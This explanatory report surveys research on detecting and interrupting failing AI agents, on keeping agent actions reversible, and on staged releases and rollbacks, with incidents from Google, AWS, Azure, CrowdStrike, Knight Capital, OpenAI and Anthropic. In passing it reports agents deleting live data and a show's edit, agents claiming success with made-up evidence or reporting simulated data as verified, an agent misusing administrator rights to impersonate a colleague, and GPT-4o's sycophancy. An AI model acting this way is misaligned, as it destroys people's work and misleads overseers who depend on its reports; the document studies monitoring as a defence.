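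Some victims of a deletion may not have a copy to restore from. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

### How strict should detection be?

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, argues that three factors should decide how closely operators monitor an agent:

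- **Stakes:** how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Handling financial data is high-stakes, and scheduling a meeting usually isn't.
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can correct the failure. The examples of irreversible actions are payments, deletions and sent messages.
- **Affordances:** what the agent has the power to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one with a fixed procedure.

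The stakes of an agent's task determine how much harm an error can do, and the reversibility of its actions determines *T*, the time until that harm becomes permanent. The agent's powers determine how far the error can spread before someone notices it. An agent that rewrites a web page in a test environment may need only occasional checks, while one that chooses its own tools and moves money needs a check before each transfer.

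Monitoring every agent strictly would be expensive, since Partnership on AI estimates that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Operators also need to know what their agents can do. PocketOS would probably have rated its agent as fairly safe, because it was working on a test system. But the agent's token let it delete live data, and nobody at the company knew. Srikumar argues for monitoring in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* on the related grounds that restrictions alone work only against failures that someone has predicted.

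### Four ways to keep actions reversible

Operators can also change how reversible an action is. The four main methods intervene at different times.

| Method | What happens to a wrong action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A person can refuse it before it happens | Tired or badly informed people approve it |
| Delayed execution | It waits, and anyone who notices can cancel it | Correct actions have to wait too |
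| Soft deletion | The data disappear from use, but the system keeps them for a set time | It protects only against deletion |
| Isolated backup | The data are lost, and operators restore them from a copy the agent can't reach | Work since the last copy is lost, and restoring takes time |

Of the four, only an approval gate relies on a person to recognise the error before the agent acts. People stop reading approval requests when they are frequent, so the gate suits rare actions with large consequences, such as deleting a live database.

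Delayed execution and soft deletion instead give people time to notice an error from its effects or from a later check. How much they help depends on detection latency. Suppose a system keeps deleted data for 48 hours, and the time until someone notices a wrong deletion follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. The share of wrong deletions that someone notices in time is

$$1 - e^{-48/m}.$$

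Suppose deleted data can be restored for 48 hours and the time taken to notice a deletion is exponentially distributed. The chance of noticing in time is 98% if the mean is 12 hours, but only 25% if the mean is a week. A 48-hour period is ample for a live database, whose absence is obvious within minutes, but much too short for an archive that people open once a year.

Railway chose this method after the PocketOS deletion. It already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and it extended the delay to the kind of request the agent had used. With that delay, there would still have been almost two days to cancel the deletion when Crane sent a message ten minutes later.

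Soft deletion does not protect data that an agent overwrites rather than deletes. If an agent sets every price in a shop to zero, the old prices are lost unless the system also keeps earlier versions. Soft deletion also fails if the agent has permission to empty the store of deleted items.

Backups need the same separation. The PocketOS backups would have protected the company against a faulty update to the database, but the command that deleted the volume also deleted them. An isolated backup has to be in a different place and require different login details, so that no single command or stolen token can destroy both the data and its backup. Operators also have to practise restoring it, or they may not learn how long that takes until an emergency.

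Soft deletion and backups can't undo the disclosure once an agent has sent private data to an outsider. Operators have to stop the message before it leaves, by requiring approval or by delaying it long enough for someone to check it.

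## When do AI agents' errors become visible, and does interrupting help?

Holding back an agent's message gives someone time to check it, but the check works only if the error is visible by then. In 2026, several research groups examined recorded agent runs step by step to find when errors begin and when they first become visible. Others tested interrupting agents mid-run, which can improve the result but can also make it much worse.

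### From the first error to the visible failure

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced each of 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to its failure. Most of the runs came from teams of agents that worked together to look up answers to questions. In the 88 runs with comparable step counts, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The visible symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps (67% of the run) later.

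The gap is long partly because the researchers counted as the symptom the step where an agent gave its wrong final answer, or where the run ended, so an early error nearly always has a long gap. Many of the errors might have been noticed sooner, because in 68 of the 95 runs (72%) something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 60 runs (88% of the 68), they had the evidence but ignored it. They never mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

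In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the wrong belief behind it, so the same loop came back in another form.

Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. A restore would have left that fault in place, so the agents would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had already spread to state that this restore would not have reverted.

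The language model Claude did all of this annotation. The researchers report no check of its agreement with human annotators, but they did compare its choice of the first error with existing human labels for the "decisive" mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. Nobody re-ran the agents, so the figures for restoring are Claude's judgements about what would have happened. The sample also contains only failed runs. An agent that corrects its error usually succeeds and is therefore excluded, so the lack of successful repairs in the sample is weak evidence of how often agents repair their errors.

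*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that Wang and colleagues cite, includes successful runs as well as failed ones. It covers 1,794 runs by coding agents working through a command line, of which 1,184 failed. The agents ran on three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four with open weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). A language model drafted the labels here too, but two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label.

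| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the decisive error | 7 |
| The run passes the point after which it never recovers | 12 |
| The first visible sign of the error appears | 16 |
| The run ends | 27 |

The median gap within a single run is only one step, so there is usually less time to save a run than the roughly five steps implied by these medians. In 39% of the failed runs there was no gap at all, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. "Never recovers" means only that the agent did not recover by itself, so outside help might still have worked later.

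In one run, the agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when another command reported that there was no project there.

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, so errors alone don't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones, but agents responded to a signal in time in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This fits the finding that agents often have the evidence they need but don't use it. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent then claimed success with made-up evidence, so an operator who relies on the agent's report may miss the error.

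Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could catch these failures live. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of a run and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the unrecoverable runs when given a list of the task's requirements, and 18% without one. Fewer than one failure in ten set off a warning before the run became unrecoverable.

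### Monitors that cost almost nothing per step

Having a language model judge every step can cost more than running the agent. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors that take less than a millisecond per step and learn only from successful runs. The main one works as follows:

1. It turns each step into a list of numbers that describe the text, the uncertainty of the model's word choices, and the tool call with its delay and any error.
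2. It predicts the next step's numbers from the earlier ones, using patterns from successful runs.
3. It measures how far the actual step is from the prediction.
4. It adds up these surprises with CUSUM, the running score that lets small deviations accumulate, and raises an alarm at a threshold set on successful runs.

Dubey deliberately introduced faults into live runs and measured what share the monitor caught. The results varied widely across the nine sets of runs, and not every set contained every kind of failure.

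| What goes wrong | Share caught, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same action | 48% to 100% |
| One tool error leads to another | 17% to 100% |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66% to 86% in four sets out of five |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects changes in an agent's behavior much better than errors in the content the agent works with. If a search returns last year's price list, the agent carries on as it would with the current one. Adding measurements of the content raised overall detection of corrupted material from 28% to 59%, but such measurements cannot detect a wrong number that looks plausible. The monitor also misses slow drift away from the goal, because each step looks much like the one before.

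The monitor also needs time to collect evidence. In a public collection of other developers' agent runs, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the error. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of good runs, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in that collection, no better than flagging runs at random.

Alarm thresholds don't carry over from one agent to another. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one small model and moved it to a second one with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. It worked again after Dubey recalibrated it on the second model, so a company would need new successful runs to recalibrate the monitor whenever it changed models.

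Simple checks with fixed rules did better than the statistical monitor where they applied. One check recomputed the total in an agent's answer from the figures its tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms on the same runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the catch rate to 96%. On 120 later runs, the two checks together caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. These tasks had totals to recompute and a known list of required calls, unlike a request such as "find me a good hotel".

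Most of Dubey's agents ran on small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The rest used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Failing runs or hard tasks?

Researchers usually rate failure predictors by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Reported values for several predictors fall between 0.85 and 0.94, but Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that predictors can reach such values by recognising hard tasks.

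They give an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Consider a predictor that never looks at a run and gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard one a risk of 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, so there are 100 pairs to compare. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and ties on the 18 pairs that come from the same task. Its AUROC is

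$$\frac{81 + 0.5 \times 18}{100} = 0.90,$$

although it can't tell which attempt at either task will fail.

Real benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of tasks, so nearly all the pairs compare runs of different tasks. On about 80,000 coding runs, a predictor that used only a model's past failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within a task. Early in a run, real monitors scored about 0.50 to 0.55 on pairs of attempts by the same model at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also ran Dubey's published monitor on a large set of coding runs, and it scored 0.44 to 0.55 overall through the first thirty steps.

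A predictor of hard tasks is still useful before a run starts, for example to decide which tasks to give to a person, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to stop a run in progress. In replays of recorded runs with a fixed computing budget, stopping failing runs early let the agent solve more tasks only if the monitor's within-task score reached around 0.84 to 0.93. That range applies to one set of coding tasks and accounts only for computing use, so a weaker monitor might be worth having if a failure did real damage.

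The warning signs get clearer with time. Among runs by Llama models that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. But in many of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error had already occurred by the tenth turn.

### Finding the step to return to

To roll back a run, an operator also has to know where it went wrong. Researchers test methods for finding that step by comparing the step a method picks with the one annotators labelled as decisive. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared such methods with a rule that always picks the last step, regardless of what the run contains. On three sets of simulated customer-service runs, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time and beat every method they tested on those sets.

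Most of these runs failed because the agent gave up. No single action had made success impossible, so by convention the label marks where the agent gave up, usually at the end. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a step that had put the goal out of reach in only 66 (11%). Those steps tended to fall in the middle of the run, and in those cases the last-step rule did little better than chance.

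This doesn't explain away the early errors that Wang and colleagues found, because many of their runs came from a collection in which the last-step rule is right only 12% of the time on the hand-written systems. But it means that a high score for finding the decisive step may be useless for choosing a checkpoint. If an agent stopped too soon, there may be no bad step to go back to, and the remedy is to tell it to continue.

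Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector that compares a model's internal activations with those from successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for just counting the steps. At a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would be correct if 1% failed. At the 1% failure rate, operators who stopped every flagged run would interrupt about 16 successful runs for each failing one.

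### The break-even rule

Whether those interruptions are worthwhile depends on how many runs they rescue and how many they spoil. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, put this into a formula. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail when nobody interrupts. Let *r* be the share of those failing runs that interrupting rescues, and *d* the share of good runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

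$$pr - (1-p)d.$$

This is positive if *pr* is greater than *d* − *pd*. Moving *pd* to the other side gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so interrupting helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

The researchers estimated these numbers in a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks and a small model, Qwen-3-8B. Interrupting rescued 12% of the failing runs and spoiled 56% of the good ones, so it helps only when the agent fails more than 82% of the time (0.56/0.68). The agent failed 89% of the time, just enough for interrupting to help. In 1,000 such runs, about 893 would fail and 107 would succeed. Interrupting would rescue 107 of the failures and spoil 60 of the successes, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, which matches the pilot's result. If the agent failed only half the time, interrupting would rescue 60 runs and spoil 280.

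The full test on 202 tasks found a smaller gain. The best method, which added a warning to the text the agent worked from, raised the success rate by 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. Undoing the agent's last action raised it to 7.9%. The pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated it, which isn't surprising given how little data it had on spoiled runs. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only about five of 50 tasks, so the estimate of *d* was based on very few cases. If *d* were 30%, the threshold would be 71%.

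The formula's answer is only as accurate as the estimates of *r* and *d*. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring both with the actual agent, tasks and kind of interruption, and expect that estimates from one domain will probably not hold in another.

### An accurate critic that did harm

The interruptions in these tests came from a critic, a small model trained to predict from each step whether the run would fail. Although the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, its interruptions reduced the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to about 38% on questions that require combining several facts. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by 0 to 4 percentage points, depending on the method, and Qwen-3-8B's fell by at least 2.

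In every spoiled run in this test, the agent would have answered correctly within the first step or two. After the critic interrupted, the agent dropped its correct answer and started searching, and the critic often interrupted the search too. The share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%. One suggested remedy is to forbid interruptions in the first two steps, which prevents some of the harm.

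A more accurate critic would not have helped much, because interruptions rarely rescued failing runs. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time alone, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted at random steps at the same rate. Even a perfect critic, which never interrupts a good run, would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points, depending on the model. For Qwen-3-8B the gain would have been 7.7 points. Since it failed 43% of the time alone, that means interruptions would have rescued only about 18% of its failing runs.

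Choosing the better of two finished runs would have gained more, 7 to 11 points with a perfect judge. That works for answering questions, where the discarded attempt affects nobody, but an agent that sends two versions of an email can't take back the worse one.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

One reason not to interrupt an agent is that it may fix the error itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without outside help. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

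| Model | Kind of task | Errors per run | Share the agent corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 1.9 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 1.0 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 0.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 0.7 | 33% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as the older Claude model and corrected a larger share of them. This difference of about 20 points remained on the tasks where all three desktop models had made errors. GPT-5's low figure isn't directly comparable because GPT-5 worked on different tasks through different software.

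Agents took a median of two steps to correct an error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest corrections took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents tended to recognise an error within about one step, and most of the variation was in how long the repair took. These medians exclude errors that the agents never corrected. Agents corrected about 55% of desktop errors. At least half of those corrections happened within two steps, so an error that remains after two steps has a 38% chance or less of being corrected. An operator could therefore let the agent try for two or three steps before intervening.

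Correcting only some of the errors in a run didn't seem to help. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18% of those in which they corrected some and 21% of those in which they corrected none. The higher completion rate when agents corrected every error may be partly because easy tasks are easier to complete and their errors are easier to correct.

Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to judge, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. It identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would not correct, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were right. They did not interrupt any agents, so it is unknown whether acting on these predictions would help agents complete more tasks.

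### Interruptions that helped

Other experiments have raised *r* and lowered *d* by interrupting less often and giving more specific help. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's last five steps for problems such as repeated actions or claims that don't match what the agent has observed. When it finds one, it adds a diagnosis and up to five lessons from earlier successful recoveries to the agent's text.

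The researchers copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to offer this kind of help, then gave the help to one copy and let the other continue alone. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without. The final score was better with help in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25. Sentry itself classified the recoveries, but people who checked 99 of its classifications agreed with 82% of them.

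This result is compatible with the break-even rule. For a single interruption, *p* is the chance that this run will fail, and that chance is high for runs already stuck in a loop. On a simulated shopping site, the agent's average score was 0.17 without help, 0.47 with Sentry and 0.14 when the researchers interrupted without first checking whether the agent needed help. Most of these tests used another small model, Qwen3.5-9B.

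In Dubey's system, when a rule-based check found an error, the agent was rolled back to the last step where it had gathered facts and run again from there. This rescued 16% of 55 wrong runs when the agent just tried again, and 45% when it was also told which check had failed. Telling it the details of the failure, which included the correct total in about half the cases, rescued only 36%. Across all 120 runs, the best version raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It spoiled no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them. Since *d* was zero, the break-even failure rate was also zero, and any rescue improved the overall success rate.

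Agents also stray from advice as they work. In *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents were given a diagnosis of their failed attempt before they tried again. They followed it at first, but 29% had violated it by the fifth tool call and more than half by the thirteenth. The paper therefore introduces a system that repeats the correction when the agent departs from it. With this system, an agent running on Qwen3.7-max completed 59% of the simulated banking tasks it had previously failed, compared with about 27% when it just tried again. With GPT-5.4, the system's figure was 65%. The benchmark showed which attempts had failed, but in practice someone would first have to detect the failure.

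### Waiting before an irreversible action

These experiments score agents by whether they complete the task. On that measure, a spoiled run is as bad as a failure that nobody prevented, and it makes no difference whether the failed agent left a menu open or emptied a bank account. For an agent that may do lasting damage, the rule needs a further term. Suppose a failure costs *K* times as much as a spoiled run, and a rescue avoids the whole cost. Interrupting is then worthwhile if

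$$p > \frac{d}{Kr+d}.$$

With the pilot's values of *r* and *d*, the threshold is 82% if the two costs are equal, 32% if a failure is 10 times as costly and 4.5% if it is 100 times as costly. Clumsy interruptions that make a question-answering agent perform much worse may therefore be justified for an agent that moves money.

Even this understates the case for stopping. Suppose an agent is about to delete the wrong folder, and an interruption confuses it so much that it abandons the task. A benchmark would record a failure with or without the interruption, but only the interruption saves the folder. When the goal is to prevent harm, *r* should count every harmful action the interruption blocks, even if the agent doesn't finish its task.

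The time an agent takes to correct itself matters too. If it opens the wrong menu, it can close the menu a few steps later and lose almost nothing. If it enters the wrong recipient and the next step sends the payment, *T* is one step. At least half of the self-corrections on desktop tasks took two steps or more, and agents never corrected 45% of the errors. If errors before a payment follow the same pattern, more than 70% of them would still be there when the payment was sent. Waiting for the agent to correct itself is reasonable while its actions can be undone, but an action that is irreversible or hard to recover from needs a check before it happens.

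None of the experiments tested this directly, because their agents had little opportunity to do lasting harm. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the agent took no action on a shared or outside system. They also describe a separate case, set in a simulated company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would not change the account name back. A task-completion score would be the same if the agent had only waited.

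Predicting failures and interrupting agents may be less useful with newer models. Nearly all the agents in these studies ran on small models or on ones from 2025 or earlier, and the few larger ones from 2026 have since had successors. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more capable models' failures were harder to predict. The within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. More capable agents also fail less often, so fewer will exceed the break-even failure rate for ordinary tasks. Operators will have less reason to interrupt such agents in general, and less warning when one is about to do something irreversible. Requiring approval for every action of a certain kind, such as deleting live data, doesn't depend on that warning.

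## How are bad releases of software and AI models caught and withdrawn?

A fault in a new version of a model, or of the software around it, can affect every user who receives that version, while an error in one agent's run affects only one task. Changes to programs and their settings trigger most of Google's incidents, according to *Canarying Releases*, the company's guide for engineers who run large services.

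Testing before release can't find every fault, because test systems differ from the live service and users do things that nobody thought to test. Many companies therefore use staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first and others get it only if no fault appears. Engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

### How much a small first stage saves

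Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and an update raises its error rate from 1% to 2%. The CUSUM alarm needs about 3,500 requests to detect this, and engineers then take an hour to withdraw the update.

If everyone gets the update at once, the alarm sounds after 3.5 seconds, but the faulty version handles another 3.6 million requests in the hour after that. If only 1% of requests go to the new version, it handles ten a second and the alarm sounds after 350 seconds. It handles another 36,000 in the following hour, for a total of about 40,000. Detection takes 100 times as long, but the faulty version handles about 90 times fewer requests.

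In general, let *N* be the number of requests the alarm needs, *r* the service's requests per second, *f* the share that goes to the new version and *R* the response time in seconds. The number of requests exposed to the fault is

$$N + f r R.$$

The alarm needs the same evidence whatever the size of the stage, so a smaller stage reduces only the exposure during the response.

| Share of requests | Time to alarm | Exposed, one-hour response | Exposed, one-minute response |
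|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 seconds | 3,603,500 | 63,500 |
| 10% | 35 seconds | 363,500 | 9,500 |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 39,500 | 4,100 |
| 0.1% | 58 minutes | 7,100 | 3,560 |
| 0.01% | 10 hours | 3,860 | 3,506 |

With a one-minute response, making a stage smaller than 1% saves very little and delays every good release. A very small stage may also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one request in a million, it would occur about once every 28 hours in a 1% stage of this service. According to Google's guide, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet time of day may not reveal them.

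The table assumes that the alarm monitors the new version separately. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, which could pass for ordinary variation. Google therefore recommends comparing the new version with the old one while both are running. Comparing the service before and after a release is riskier, because users may behave differently on Monday than on Sunday.

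### Waiting periods and automatic rollback

A stage has to last long enough for a fault to show. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described how a typical team releases a change:

1. The new version goes to a single machine, which handles at most about 10% of the requests in its area. The release system waits at least an hour.
2. The version spreads through one region with little traffic, followed by a wait of at least 12 hours.
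3. It goes to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.
4. It goes to larger and larger groups of regions, with at least two to four hours between groups.

The whole process takes four or five working days. Each wait, which engineers call bake time, also requires a minimum number of requests, for example 100 to a particular function. That is enough to reveal a function that always fails, but a fault that affects 1% of requests has a 37% chance of not occurring in 100.

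Throughout the release, software monitors alarms for errors, slow responses and overloaded machines. If an alarm goes off, the software automatically restores the previous version. AWS reports that this rollback has often begun by the time the engineer on duty responds. Some teams also roll back faster than they release, installing a new version on 5% of their machines at a time but restoring the old one on 33% at a time.

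An automatic rollback works only if the old version can still run. If the new version has stored data in a format that the old version can't read, rolling back causes a second fault. AWS teams therefore run the two versions side by side before release, and reviewers check whether each change can be undone. Teams also avoid releases at night and at weekends, when an engineer would take longer to respond if the automatic rollback were not enough.

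A team can sometimes avoid a rollback by using a feature flag, a setting that turns one part of a program on or off. AWS notes that a team can install new code with a feature turned off, turn it on later, and turn it off again if it causes problems, while leaving the release's other changes in place. But changing a flag can break a service as badly as changing its code, so AWS puts flag changes through the same stages and automatic rollback as code changes.

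### When the fault appears after the checks

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service, carries internet traffic to its customers' websites through more than 210 sites worldwide. Customers expect changes to their settings to take effect within minutes, so Microsoft used to send each change through all its rollout stages in 5 to 10 minutes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a failure of this process on 29 October 2025, when a faulty configuration passed the health check at every stage because it crashed the servers only later, during a background clean-up task.

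By then the configuration had reached every site. The release system had also saved it as the "last known good" version, the one automatic rollback would restore. The checks had run often enough, but each ran too early to catch the crash.

Recovery took about 4.5 hours. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a later post in the same series, explains that a defect made the servers discard their stored copies of customers' settings. The servers then had to rebuild the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers.

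Microsoft now makes each server finish processing a new configuration before it reports success, so a crash of this kind shows within 10 seconds. It also lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes, then cut it to about 20 minutes by March 2026. Each server also now loads every new configuration first in a separate process that handles no customer traffic. In a drill in January 2026, engineers released a deliberately faulty configuration. It crashed only this process, and the system stopped the update within about 5 seconds.

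People can also override a safeguard that works. Three weeks before the October crash, the same release system blocked another faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up and caused an outage, mainly in Europe and Africa.

### CrowdStrike: withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired over days

Part of CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that used 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

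CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch had existed since February without causing a failure. Earlier rules and the tests accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. The program that checked rules before release assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the new rules.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing them, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then the rules had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

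The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the rules. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart these computers on a wired network, which connects sooner than Wi-Fi. If that didn't work, someone had to repair each computer by hand, and encrypted computers might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connected to its service was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

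A smaller first stage would have helped more than faster detection. If the rules reached computers at a steady rate, withdrawing them in half the time would still have left more than 4 million affected. Releasing them to 1% of computers first would have limited the number to about 85,000, even if CrowdStrike had taken 78 minutes to withdraw them.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It didn't release the detection rules in stages because it treated them as data rather than code and wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. It has since added stages and waiting periods for the rules, and customers can choose when to receive them.

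### Knight Capital: a rollback that made things worse

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial-markets regulator, the SEC, describes how a rollback spread a fault at the stockbroker Knight Capital. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight wrote new code for the system that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges, to support a trading programme starting on 1 August 2012. From 27 July, it installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

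The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005, however, Knight moved the part that counted the shares, and it had not tested Power Peg since. The new code reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on, so when orders with that flag arrived on 1 August, the server kept sending orders to the exchanges without limit.

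In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

A stage of a release provides evidence only if the new version does real work during that stage. Knight's staged installation gave little protection because the programme that used the code had not yet begun. The first servers to receive the code had apparently processed none of the relevant orders by the time Knight updated the last ones.

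Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders.

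While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The old code had been safe only while no order used that flag. The engineers restored the code without changing the orders, so the system ran a combination of code and orders that had never existed before the release. Disconnecting the system from the exchanges would have stopped the losses before anyone diagnosed the problem, but the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to do this. Practising the rollback with the new kind of order could have revealed the problem beforehand.

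### Faults in AI services

A faulty AI model is harder to notice than a crashed computer because it usually still gives fluent answers. Three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show how long such faults can last.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was too agreeable, flattering users, reinforcing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive actions.

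*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the second incident, in which the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models had three separate faults. A routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token.

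Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates of three changes that affected its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026. Anthropic first lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning. A bug then repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, a new instruction limited the length of the agent's messages.

| Fault | Onset | Detection | Reversal | Time from onset to reversal |
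|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Clear by 27 April | New prompt late on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | About 3 days to the prompt, 5 to the end of the rollback |
| Claude: routing | 5 August 2025 | Investigation began in late August | Fix from 4 September, complete by 18 September | 30 to 44 days |
| Claude: wrong characters | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
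| Claude: compiler | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September in one model, later in another | 4 and 12 September | About 10 and 18 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Complaints began soon afterwards | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Finding the cause took over a week | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | Broader tests, by 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |

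The last column includes response time as well as detection latency. Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning setting, and users soon complained about it. The company first tried to make the setting easier to find and change, so it spent most of the 34 days deciding what to do. The routing fix took another two weeks to reach every platform.

OpenAI's fastest remedy was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This removed much of the problem without replacing the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. A system prompt therefore works somewhat like a feature flag and carries the same risk. The length limit that made Claude Code worse was also a system prompt change.

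### Why detection was slow

Both companies already tested new versions on small groups before full release. Those tests missed these faults, mainly because nobody was measuring what would have revealed them.

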